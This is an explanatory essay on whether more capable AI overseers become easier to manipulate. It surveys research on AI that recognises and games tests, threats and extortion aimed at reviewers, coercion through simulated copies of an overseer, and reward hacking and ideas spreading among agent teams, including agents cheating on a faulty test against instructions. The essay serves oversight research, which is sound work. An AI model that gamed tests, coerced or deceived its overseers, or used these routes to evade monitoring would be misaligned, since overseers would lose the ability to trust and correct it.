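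All this depends on the AI being unable to recognise a simulation. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant it thinks is 50% likely to be misaligned. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in 1% of tests, passing all 1,000 reduces the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise the tests, it will pass them all, and the probability stays at 50%.

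Recognising a test doesn't require deliberate planning. The same paper describes an experiment in which researchers tried to prevent digital organisms from replicating quickly by measuring their replication rate in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in every episode except those. When an AI behaves differently in simulations, it in effect tells its overseer what to predict, and an overseer who trusts the simulation may be more confident in a wrong verdict than one who never ran it.

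### Acting on a policy instead of a prediction

In the original model, Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always chooses the best response to what it learns, and they acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply. The overseer's loss in the commitment game depends on this assumption. If the overseer instead commits to ordering changes whatever the simulation shows, the AI gets 1 from L and nothing from R, so it chooses L and the overseer gets 2 again. The overseer can still predict the AI, but the AI can no longer use those predictions to influence the overseer. A binding promise never to use the password would also solve the password game.

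If the AI chooses R anyway, the policy requires the overseer to order changes that ruin a usable program. If this happens with probability r, the policy gives the overseer an average payoff of 2(1 − r), compared with 1 for responding case by case to an AI that always chooses R. So the policy is better as long as r is below one half.

The AI must also know about the policy, or have adapted to it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which committing to an even mixture of two actions raises a player's payoff from 2 to 3.5, even though one of the actions is better for that player whatever the other side does. The player gains only if the other side observes the commitment. In AI training, using the same grading rule repeatedly can replace an announcement. A rule that always sends programs back for changes trains the AI to choose L, while a grader who picks the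 best response to each program trains it to choose R.

An overseer that doubts its own resolve could delegate the decision. Schelling gives an example in which a player who moves second would get 1, but keeps 3 by irrevocably handing the move to a third party with different incentives, even after paying for the third party's reward. An overseer could similarly leave the final decision to a reviewer who never sees predictions about the AI, provided that the overseer can't overrule the reviewer later.

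Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a general argument for choosing policies in advance. An agent that chooses among policies can always imitate one that responds to each observation as it comes, because responding that way is itself a policy, but the reverse is not true. However, once the overseer has seen that the AI chose R, the overseer can get 1 instead of 0 by abandoning the policy. If the AI expects the overseer to do so, the policy offers no protection.

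### When the better predictor gets less

Commitment can also favour the party with less computing power. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Vladimir Slepnev, between a human and an AI that can simulate the human perfectly. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human expects the AI to predict their number, and so writes 9. The AI predicts this and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing.

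The human needed only a general idea of how the AI makes decisions. If a highly capable overseer took the AI's place, a much weaker AI could exploit the overseer's predictive ability in the same way. The overseer could defend itself with a policy of always writing 5. An AI that knew about the policy would also write 5, but one that didn't might still write 9, leaving both with nothing. If k is the probability that the AI knows about the policy, the overseer earns 5k on average by following it. Giving in earns 1, so the policy is better when k is above one fifth.

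A related puzzle in decision theory, *agent simulates predictor*, builds on Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1 million in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Normally the predictor is more powerful than the agent. In Gary Drescher's version, the agent can fully simulate the predictor, while the predictor has only a general understanding of how the agent reasons.

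The agent first works out whether the closed box is full. It then treats the contents as settled, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. The predictor understands this much about the agent and leaves the closed box empty. The agent correctly foresees that, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. An agent that couldn't simulate the predictor, and took only the closed box because it expected the predictor to anticipate that choice, would have got $1 million.

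An overseer could face the same problem after promising to reward an AI for reporting its own mistakes. Suppose the AI reports them only if it expects the overseer to keep the promise. If the overseer can predict whether the AI will report, it may decide that withholding the reward won't change what the AI does, and so see no reason to give it. An AI that understands this about its overseer won't report its mistakes, even if it can't simulate the overseer.

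Extra computing power hurts the agent here only when combined with a certain way of reasoning. In one formal model of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has more computing power, but the agent reasons from stronger axioms, which let it prove that the predictor's conclusions are true. That agent takes only the closed box and gets $1 million. When the agent instead has more computing power and the predictor has the stronger axioms, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. This is arguably the right choice, because the agent has no proof that the predictor reasons soundly.

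As in the commitment game, a possible remedy is to choose a policy before making the prediction. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes that an agent do this early, before it has worked out what the predictor will do, when it can still see that its policy affects the contents of the box. An agent that always takes only the closed box gives up $1,000 whenever the predictor fails to recognise this policy and leaves the box empty, but the policy is still worthwhile if the predictor recognises it more than one time in a thousand. The post nevertheless calls the approach "just a dirty trick" that provides no insight. The overseer must also decide how much to work out before settling on a policy.

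In the games so far, only one side could run detailed simulations. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies two AI agents that both watch a simulation of their own interaction before they act. They play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A single simulation does not remove the incentive to defect, because agents who have watched it know that they are real and can safely defect.

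The result changes if the simulated agents also watch simulations, whose agents watch further simulations, with a 1% chance at each level that the device fails to run another. There are then 99 simulated interactions on average for each real one, and the agents cannot tell which kind they are in. An agent that defects is probably in a simulation, where defecting earns it nothing and may cause the real agents to stop cooperating. The game becomes equivalent to a repeated game, and the agents can sustain cooperation by agreeing to defect as soon as they see a defection. But one agent can use the same punishment to extort the other, for example by defecting whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten and requiring the other to cooperate anyway.

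## Threats from an AI that is only predicted or simulated

Suppose an overseer must decide whether to approve an AI and has promised to read nothing the AI writes. Thinking about the AI could still change the decision in three ways. If the overseer simulates the AI closely enough to reproduce its words, reading the simulation's output amounts to reading a message from the AI. If the overseer concludes that the AI would retaliate against a rejection, the overseer may approve it for that reason alone. And if the overseer believes that the AI is running many simulations of this same review, the overseer may wonder whether it is inside one of them, where the AI decides what happens next.

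A weak overseer cannot accurately predict or simulate an AI, so these threats are relevant to the view that greater cognitive capability makes overseers more manipulable. Almost all the support for them comes from arguments and thought experiments.

### When a simulation amounts to a message

An overseer can predict that an AI would argue for its own release without hearing the argument. If the overseer runs the AI and reads the transcript, they will miss the same flaws in the argument as they would in a real message. If they only imagine what the AI would say, they have to make up the argument themselves, so it can't be cleverer than they are.

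Asking a simulation narrower questions gives the overseer only partial protection. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, but 20 such answers can pick out one of about a million messages. If the simulated AI understood how the overseer would use its answers, it could choose them for their effect. Vice's *The Superintelligent AI Says You're Just a Daydream* raises the same problem for scientists who confine a superintelligent AI to a simulated world. The scientists need some output to learn anything, and even watching the AI gives it a way to affect them.

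The AI doesn't have to intend any of this. An overseer who runs a simulation 1,000 times and studies only the most impressive argument is selecting for persuasiveness, much as training an AI on human approval would.

If the overseer is itself an AI, the simulated mind's arguments might not be the only danger. In the Arbital entry *Modeling distant superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety writer who founded the forum LessWrong, warns that an AI could simulate a hostile superintelligence internally and lose control of it. He doesn't describe a mechanism, so this danger is so far hypothetical.

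### A threat that nobody sends

An *acausal threat* works only because the target predicts it by reasoning about the threatener. *Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong wiki article, describes the best-known example. In 2010 a forum user called Roko argued that a powerful future AI would have an incentive to torture people who had imagined it but had not helped to build it. Roko meant this as an objection to building that kind of AI, and other users generally rejected the argument.

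The article explains the idea with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice acts before Bob exists. Bob's code makes him do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. If Alice knows the code and is certain that Bob will exist, she seems to have a reason to pay. In oversight, Alice could be a reviewer and Bob an AI that may gain power even if she rejects it, perhaps because another reviewer approves it.

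The argument that such threats could influence an overseer has four premises:

1. The overseer accurately predicts that the AI would punish a rejection.
2. The AI can predict how the overseer will respond.
3. A disposition to punish pays off for the AI if the overseer would give in, and only then.
4. The overseer would give in.

A simple model shows how the premises interact. Let d be the probability that the overseer predicts the threat, and y the probability that an overseer who has predicted it gives in. The AI gains G if the overseer gives in, and otherwise pays C to carry out the punishment. Committing itself to punish is worthwhile on average if dyG > (1 − dy)C, which means

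dy > C / (G + C).

If G is 10 and C is 1, the threshold is about 9.1%. With made-up probabilities for three overseers:

| Overseer | Predicts the threat (d) | Gives in (y) | Both (dy) | Does threatening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagines the AI vaguely | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | No |
| Predicts the AI well | 90% | 20% | 18% | Yes |
| Predicts the AI well and is firmer | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | No |

An overseer who is easily frightened can still be safe if it fails to predict the AI's threats. If another overseer predicts them reliably, it can be worth threatening even though it gives in much less often. An overseer who predicts threats 90% of the time has to give in less than about 10% of the time to avoid being worth threatening, so overseers who get better at predicting threats may also need to become correspondingly firmer.

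People are probably close to the first row. Raemon argues in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that making a specific deal with an AI by simulating it would take an enormous brain, and would personally want one at least the size of a planet. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even deliberately. But a commenter on Raemon's post worries that this reassurance will no longer hold once advanced AI exists, because AIs may be able to model one another in ways that people can't. If so, an AI overseer would lack the protection that a human one has.

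Better prediction can also help overseers recognise empty threats, which may frighten someone with only a vague picture of the AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that a blackmailing AI would most like its target to believe the threat without the AI having to use any resources to carry it out. Raemon reports that LessWrong's moderators hear from a new user worried about such threats about once a month. No AI has encouraged the fear in these cases, so it is a mistake rather than manipulation. Greater cognitive ability should make this mistake rarer, although it also makes genuine threats possible.

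The second premise concerns the AI's ability to predict the overseer. Suppose all overseers predict the threat, but 10% always give in and 90% always refuse. With the payoffs above, an AI that can't tell them apart gains 0.1 on average by threatening everyone (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1). An AI that can tell them apart threatens only those who give in. Being easy to predict therefore protects overseers who refuse but endangers those who give in. Greater cognitive capability could raise or lower an overseer's risk of being threatened, because it may make the overseer harder to predict but also better at proving that it will refuse.

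### Why the AI might not follow through

Once a reviewer has rejected an AI, punishing the reviewer uses up resources and can't change the rejection. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, an agent considers only what its action will cause, so the AI wouldn't punish the reviewer. A reviewer who knew that the AI reasoned this way could ignore the threat of punishment.

Roko relied instead on what LessWrong writers call a logical decision theory, which also accounts for correlations between similar reasoning processes. If Alice has modelled Bob accurately, she in effect has a copy of his code in her head. Bob may then treat his policy and her prediction of it as a single choice, and see a reason to punish.

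It is unsettled whether these theories recommend making threats or giving in to them. According to *Roko's basilisk*, nobody has formally shown that any of them recommends giving in to blackmail, or worked out how to define an equilibrium without blackmail. Philosophers also dispute the theories themselves. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee publicly discusses a paper in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defended one of the theories, and says he thinks they are wrong.

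However, an AI could become disposed to punish without holding any theory. As in the commitment game, if overseers give better ratings to an AI they expect to retaliate, training will favour retaliation. A powerful AI may also lose little by punishing. If C falls from 1 to 0.1 in the model, the threshold falls from 9.1% to about 1%, and the third overseer in the table becomes worth threatening again.

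### Refusing to give in

The wiki article's general remedy is a credible commitment never to give in to blackmail, even when giving in would be better in the short term. This commitment lowers y in the model. Ability may help an overseer see why the policy is worthwhile and keep to it, but it may equally help the overseer find reasons to make an exception.

Yudkowsky has suggested a less rigid policy. Suppose two players must agree how to split $10 or get nothing, and one demands $6 instead of a fair $5. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the demand earns slightly less than $5 on average. In the number game described earlier, the human wrote 9 and the AI, which could simulate the human, settled for 1. Under Yudkowsky's policy, the AI would settle with a probability slightly below 5/9, so writing 9 would earn the human slightly less on average than the $5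 from a fair split. If the human still wrote 9, the AI would average about 56 cents, compared with $1 from always settling and nothing from always refusing.

Either policy requires the overseer to recognise a threat. Suppose an overseer predicts that an AI will do poor work unless it gets more computing time. If the AI needs the time, the overseer should act on the prediction. If the AI would hold back only because it expects the overseer to respond, this is extortion. To distinguish the two cases, the overseer has to work out what the AI would do if it expected its demands to be ignored, which takes detailed modelling that a cautious overseer might want to avoid.

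Refusing to give in to a threat can also leave both sides worse off, because an AI that committed itself before it could learn of the overseer's policy may carry out the threat. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds several popular arguments for this overconfident.

### Many possible threateners

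Anyone who can imagine an AI that punishes rejection can also imagine one that punishes approval. If the two are equally likely and equally severe, the threats cancel out. Raemon argues that dealing with distant superintelligences would probably mean dealing with many of them, with their own norms and laws, and compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults.

Opposing threats from hypothetical future AIs tend to balance, because people have little reason to expect one demand more than its opposite. This protects overseers less against an AI under review, which is a particular system whose demands they may be able to work out. Greater cognitive ability weakens the protection further, because the threats no longer balance once an overseer can tell that one is 2% likely and the other 1%.

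In *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch makes a broader case against worrying about individual threats. Critch argues that distant civilisations would rarely need to simulate each other, because working out arguments or proofs about each other takes much less computation. Critch cites a theorem called Payor's lemma to show that such reasoning needn't be circular. Let x be the statement that two agents cooperate, and suppose they both cooperate if they can prove the statement "if x is provable, then x is true". A proof of x would also give them a proof of that statement, because an if-then statement is true whenever its conclusion is true. So if x is provable, the agents cooperate, which makes x true. The agents can follow this reasoning too, so they can prove the if-then statement and therefore cooperate.

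The lemma is proved, but it applies only to agents that already follow such a rule. Agents that benefit from cooperating have a reason to adopt one, while a potential victim of threats has no comparable reason to adopt a rule of giving in. But the lemma also implies that if short arguments can replace simulations, overseers may be able to infer an AI's threat long before they have the planet-sized brains that Raemon has in mind.

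The rest of Critch's case is informal. Critch suggests that civilisations reasoning about one another would tend to settle on norms of respecting boundaries. One proposed norm is that if someone lets you affect their beliefs, you should give them true and helpful beliefs. An AI that followed this norm would not manipulate its overseer, but Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not discover and obey such norms automatically.

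Commenters on the post questioned other steps. One suggested that most of the parties might be unaligned AIs that other civilisations had created by accident. Another expected some simulations to happen anyway, because civilisations would combine several methods. A third found none of the arguments persuasive.

### Doubting whether the review is real

An AI that can't reach its overseer may be able to threaten a copy of the overseer. Adam Elga's 2004 paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes the basic case. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. An organisation that he knows never lies tells him in a message that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, that the duplicate is reading the same message, and that it will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think it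 equally likely that he is the original or the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

Elga defends the even odds with another example. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. Both wake up with the same memories. Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

- The chance of heads is 10%.
- It would still be 10% if Al learned that he was the original.
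- It would still be 10% if Al learned that either the coin landed heads and he is the original, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

The second claim makes "tails and original" nine times as likely as "heads and original", and the third does the same for "tails and duplicate". The two tails cases are therefore equally likely, at 45% each, which leaves 5% for each of the heads cases. The probability of being the original is 45% plus 5%, or 50%.

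The calculation is valid if the claims are true, but Elga acknowledges that the third claim is controversial. *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil* (Marcoci, 2018) argues that Elga's case for even odds repeats the mistake people make in the Monty Hall problem when they stay with their first choice of door. *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* (Weatherson, 2005) objects that principles like Elga's confuse uncertainty with measurable risk and tend to produce incoherent beliefs in some paradoxical situations.

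Elga's principle gives equal odds only to duplicates that exist in the same possible world. Elga calls it absurd to give equal odds to every situation that would feel the same, such as being a brain in a vat. So an overseer who merely imagines that an AI might have made a duplicate doesn't face the even odds that Dr. Evil does, because Dr. Evil knows his duplicate exists.

In his Arbital essay *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, Christiano describes how a small suspicion could nevertheless grow. He imagines an AI called A that does whatever it predicts its user would do. A human makes the decision instead 1% of the time, which keeps A's predictions accurate. A then receives a message asking it to run a program. The program would create N copies of A in its present state, but whenever a copy tried to consult the human, it would reach software that always returns the answer "run the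 program".

The real user would delete the message. But if A is one of the copies, the correct prediction is that its "user" will run the program. A therefore has to estimate whether it is a copy. Let ε be the probability that an attacker is already running the program, and p the probability that A decides to run it. The probability that the copies exist is then

q = ε + p − εp.

A could estimate its chance of being a copy by comparing the expected number of copies with the one original, which gives qN/(qN + 1). Or it could multiply the probability that the program is running by the share of As that would then be copies, which gives qN/(N + 1). It could also ignore the possibility of simulation. Because A imitates its predicted user, its chance of running the program equals its estimate. That feeds back into q, so A's willingness to run the program makes it likelier that it is already a copy.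 If ε is 0.1%, A ends up running the program with these probabilities:

| A's way of reasoning | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Compares expected numbers | 99% | 99.99% |
| Multiplies probabilities | 9% | 91% |
| Ignores simulations | 0% | 0% |

The threat has almost no content, yet it works on an AI that only does what its user would do. The best protected version of this AI ignores the argument, much like a person with what Scott Alexander calls epistemic learned helplessness.

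Christiano thinks the problem is probably not fatal and discusses several defences. One is to add a watchdog that consults a human whenever it estimates more than a one-in-a-million chance that the user would judge an action a critical failure. Even if the watchdog shared A's 99.99% confidence that it was in a simulation, it would still assign a one-in-10,000 chance to the situation being real, 100 times the cutoff. To get past it, an attacker would need about a million copies if the watchdog compares expected numbers, and about a billion if it multiplies probabilities. Another defence is to share human corrections among many AIs. If a million AIs faced the same decision, each with a 1% chance of human involvement, about 10,000 would get a correction at once.

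Christiano thinks the most promising defence is to build systems that understand that copies of them may exist but don't change their behaviour as a result. He offers no method for building such systems, but he expects even fairly weak reasoners to show the problem, which would give researchers time to study it.

### A correct belief that still misleads

In Christiano's example the attacker sends a message, but an AI might reach the same doubt on its own. *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) considers an AI whose goals refer to whoever is causing its inputs, such as the programmers at the keyboard. A distant superintelligence could simulate many such AIs, making itself the most likely cause of the AI's inputs. This would work only if the local AI reasoned about the causes of what it observes, expected distant superintelligences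 to use logical decision theories and care about what happens here, and had goals that such beliefs could redirect. An AI that never modeled the superintelligence would be safe, because the damage would come from the AI's own model.

Christiano's *We can imagine two regimes* (2015), part of an exchange with Yudkowsky, treated this as a failure of learning. If an AI makes a few mistakes because it suspects it is in a simulation, the mistakes are manageable as long as people correct them and none is disastrous. An AI that is 99.999% sure of this might make tens of thousands of mistakes, but Christiano hopes it would learn the general lesson after wrongly predicting that it is in a simulation for the hundredth time.

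Yudkowsky asked whether an AI would be mistaken to believe it is in a simulation. If simulating an early AI takes little compute and benefits a superintelligence, there may be millions of simulated copies, and a process that removes only false beliefs would not remove this one. Christiano answered that giving equal weight to every observer is itself a critical learning failure, and that calling the resulting beliefs true or false requires too many philosophical assumptions. On a related question, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes how its author became less sure that people should take simulators seriously if ideal reasoning does, and that the simulators' influence therefore isn't really an attack.

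The threat can undermine oversight even if the overseer correctly believes it is simulated. If the AI under review is running a million copies of its overseer and will punish any that reject it, the overseer may be right to think it is one of the copies. But it would have the same reason to approve the AI whether the AI was safe or dangerous, so its verdict would no longer be evidence of the AI's safety.

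AI overseers are much more exposed to these threats than people are, because anyone with a model's weights can copy it exactly, while nobody can copy a human reviewer. An AI judge also has ordinary reasons to doubt that a case is real, since developers run judges on many artificial test cases. This doubt could make it more careful, if it thinks someone may be checking its answers, or less careful, if it decides that nothing real depends on them. *Alignment by default* applies a hopeful version of the argument to superintelligent AI. Sparing the Earth some sunlight might take about one part in two billion of such an AI's income, and the post suggests that the AI would see a greater chance than that of being in a simulation that tests whether it spares its creators. Still, an AI that behaves well only for this reason might stop once it learned to recognise tests.

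### The dispute over modelling distant superintelligences

In Arbital's entry on the subject, Yudkowsky concludes that developers should try to keep the first advanced AIs from thinking about alien civilisations at all, unless they are extremely confident that an AI is robust and shares human values. An AI that thinks about aliens might lose control of a simulation. It might also model a superintelligence that threatens something terrible unless the AI changes its own goals and hides the change from its programmers, or create conscious beings while modelling an alien society and harm them. Yudkowsky knows of no task that would require an AI with limited goals to think about aliens.

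In his reply below the entry, Christiano calls the worry about simulating a hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning". He thinks it would matter only if AI development on Earth were so slow that speculating about aliens was a much better way to make progress. By the time an AI has enough computing power for such a simulation, he expects it to be thinking about how to think. It would then need to be well calibrated about its own robustness, a problem developers would have to solve anyway. He also thinks safety researchers should hold concerns that sound crazy to a higher standard, because weak ones make it harder to win attention for serious ones.

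Yudkowsky answered that the danger is greatest for an AI that has great cognitive power but is designed to use only a fraction of it. Such an AI could contain a smaller hostile mind that had no such limits. He agreed, however, that this would not be high on a list of problems to explain to sceptics.

Calibration here means how accurately an overseer estimates its risk of losing its judgement to an AI it simulates. Suppose an overseer gains 1 point from running the simulation but loses 1,000 if the AI takes over its judgement. Running the simulation is worthwhile if the risk is below 0.1%. An overseer that estimates the risk at 0.01% when it is really 1% will go ahead and lose a net 9 points on average. A weaker overseer that knew its limits would refuse and avoid that loss.

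Good calibration at this level would be hard to establish. Even if every failure were obvious, an overseer would need about 3,000 simulations without one to be 95% confident that the risk of failure in each was below 0.1%. Failures might not be obvious, since a successful manipulation can feel like learning something. And a clean record against weaker AIs may be little evidence of how the overseer would fare against the next one. Christiano identifies a better question than whether to think about aliens, but he assumes that developers will find an answer, and neither writer offers evidence that they will.

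Neither side's main argument applies neatly to an overseer reviewing an AI. Yudkowsky recommends not thinking about aliens because no ordinary task needs it, but predicting the AI is part of an overseer's job. Christiano calls the danger remote because an AI has better uses for its time than speculating about aliens, but simulating the system under review could be one of the most useful things an overseer does. The entry's closing remark, that an agent is safe to the extent that it can't model a dangerous mind or consider logical decision theories, does apply to overseers. Most human reviewers today can't do either, but more AI reviewers will be able to as they improve.

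### Forbidding the thought

Developers who want an AI to avoid a subject might not succeed. In the discussion of Arbital's "most probable environment" entry, Christiano called the attempt pretty futile, because if people can imagine these scenarios, sophisticated AI systems can too. He was more optimistic about straightforward ways of keeping the scenarios from causing harm.

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that banning an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences could give it a reason to remove the ban. In its scenario, developers give an AI acceptable goals and a mental block against such thoughts. The AI reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, a story about a mysterious adversary who may not be human, and starts to wonder whether its apparent creators are genuine. It then notices the block, which looks like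 a precaution by its creators but might have been installed by an alien superintelligence that already controlled the AI. Because the AI cares about its real creators, it feels obliged to remove the block and find out whether that happened.

This is a single imagined case, as the post admits, and its alternative is no more developed. The post proposes aligning the AI's "logical immune system", meaning its resistance to such influences, but its author does not know how to do this. Still, the scenario identifies an advantage of robustness over ignorance. An overseer that understands why it refuses threats has a reason to keep refusing them as it becomes more capable, whereas one that finds a gap in its own thinking has a reason to investigate it, and becomes better able to do so as its capability grows.

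People have shown some of the same tendency. Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post in 2010 and banned discussion of it on LessWrong for several years. The ban drew attention to the idea, other websites spread it, and many readers wrongly concluded that the forum's users had accepted the argument. Yudkowsky later explained that he had wanted to keep people away from any variant that might work, not to endorse Roko's version. Raemon acknowledges that it is hard to follow advice not to think about something and recommends finding another interesting subject instead, but an overseer can't do that when the subject is the AI it has to judge.

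## Overseers made of many copies or assistants

Developers can run many copies of an AI overseer, which together can check far more work than one could. Researchers use the term *amplification* for making an overseer more capable by letting it delegate to copies of itself or to AI assistants. In Christiano's version, a person answers hard questions with help from many assistants, and developers train a faster model to imitate the whole group. Copies of that model then become the assistants for the next round.

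Amplification complicates the dispute over whether more capable overseers are easier to manipulate, because it can make a group more capable without changing its members. Each copy is as easy to fool as before, and can now also be misled by messages from the other copies.

### What voting can fix

Suppose each of 10,000 copies has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming corrupted, meaning that it starts to work against the people it serves. The chance that at least one becomes corrupted is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. If one corrupted copy can spoil the final answer, the group is unreliable even though each copy is very reliable.

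Christiano's remedy, *reliability amplification*, replaces each copy with three that discuss the question, each propose an answer, and vote on the proposals. If each copy is corrupted with probability ε, the probability that at least two of the three are corrupted is 3ε² − 2ε³, which is about 3 in 100 million here. Across 10,000 such trios, the chance that at least one has a corrupted majority is about 0.03%.

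Majority voting among three copies protects against one bad copy only if the two sound copies can recognise good answers. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one, voting can't reduce the error rate below 1%. A corrupted copy that is much cleverer than the other two could also persuade them to accept a bad answer.

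Voting among copies doesn't help against an *attack*, which is an input that makes a cooperative overseer stop cooperating, whether or not anyone designed it. An argument that persuades one copy to sabotage a project will probably persuade the others. If it works on each copy 90% of the time, independently, it persuades a majority of three 97% of the time, so voting makes the group easier to corrupt than a single copy.

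### How independent AI judges are

Developers could try to avoid shared weaknesses by using different models instead of copies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Across three sets of questions, the best single model did about as well as the panel or better.

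A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation can raise that number only to about 2.6, which is 1 divided by the correlation. Identical copies that always give the same answer have a correlation of 1, so any number of them is equivalent to a single judge.

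More capable judges make fewer errors, but the errors they do make are more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels that chose the better of two answers on the same 400 pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
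| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

These figures imply that two of the small models are both wrong on about 16% of pairs, and two of the three strong models on about 5%. An attacker would therefore find fewer shared mistakes among the strong judges, but a second strong judge's agreement with the first adds less evidence than a second small judge's would. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' errors become more similar as the models improve. Some of the similarity may come from mistakes in the test's answer key, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong wherever the key is wrong.

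Retraining the same model produces judges with little independence from each other. When Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their random starting point, adding the second increased the effective number of judges by 0.11. A panel that mixed strong and weak models did better on this measure but was slightly less accurate than the three strong models alone.

All these studies measured ordinary mistakes. An AI that is trying to mislead its overseers, or has been rewarded in training for misleading them, would tend to find the inputs on which they fail together, so these correlations may understate the problem.

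### How corruption spreads

An attack doesn't have to reach every copy from outside, because a corrupted copy can pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough threshold for exponential spread. If each contact corrupts the other agent with probability p, corruption tends to grow exponentially once each corrupted agent meets more than 1/p others, which is more than 20 when p is 5%.

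*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads between AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Their instructions were not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The accepted cheat was an attack in the sense used here, although no one had planted it in that experiment.

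Catching the cheat only partly stopped it from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, copied it. The reviewer and the workers were the same model, which almost always recognised the cheat when judging work but often copied it when trying to get code through the tests. This suggests keeping those who judge an AI's work separate from those who do similar work, and keeping rejected work out of shared records. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected work would stop the spread.

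Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record left the cheat unlabelled, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. An overseer that mistakenly approves a cheat can therefore make later warnings less effective.

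The effect was smaller when a new agent took over. When the same agent continued to a second problem, it cheated 70% of the time if the record of the first problem showed an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time if that record was empty. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Regularly replacing copies with fresh ones may therefore limit the damage, provided the notes they inherit are clean.

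These agents were writing code, and only the reviewer acted as an overseer. The cheat also showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not pass, so they may have copied a useful method without changing their view of what was right. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most of the agents ran on one model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so cheating does not always spread this way.

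Papadopoulos and colleagues bred ideas for their ability to spread. They gave such an idea to one agent in a team of six, had it message the others, and checked whether those agents recorded the idea in their memory files. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents, but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 agents. Frontier models were generally less susceptible, with exceptions, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. This is some evidence that capability protects the members of a group, although the models also differed in other ways.

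In longer chains, some of the ideas changed as agents passed them on. One began as a claim about American technological dominance and ended as a concern for the Linux systems the agents ran on. Searching messages for the original wording could miss these changed versions.

However, training may make agents more easily influenced by each other. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that agents working under other agents are more effective if they follow instructions and adopt their colleagues' tactics, so training will tend to remove any habit of ignoring colleagues. An overseer made of such agents would divide work well but would be poor at resisting a corrupted colleague.

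### Making every question too simple to be an attack

Christiano's *security amplification* is an attempt to make a group harder to attack than any of its members. It relies on the idea that an attack needs a certain amount of complexity. A persuasive case for sabotage won't fit into a question such as whether 17 is greater than 12. If the group can break every hard question into questions that simple, no member will be exposed to an attack.

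Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one member, and k_0 the complexity below which members answer questions without breaking them down further. Christiano hopes that k_A is greater than k_0. The group could then split any input as complex as k_A into pieces below k_A, which are safe by definition. An attack on the group would have to be more complex than an attack on one member, and building groups out of groups would increase the required complexity again.

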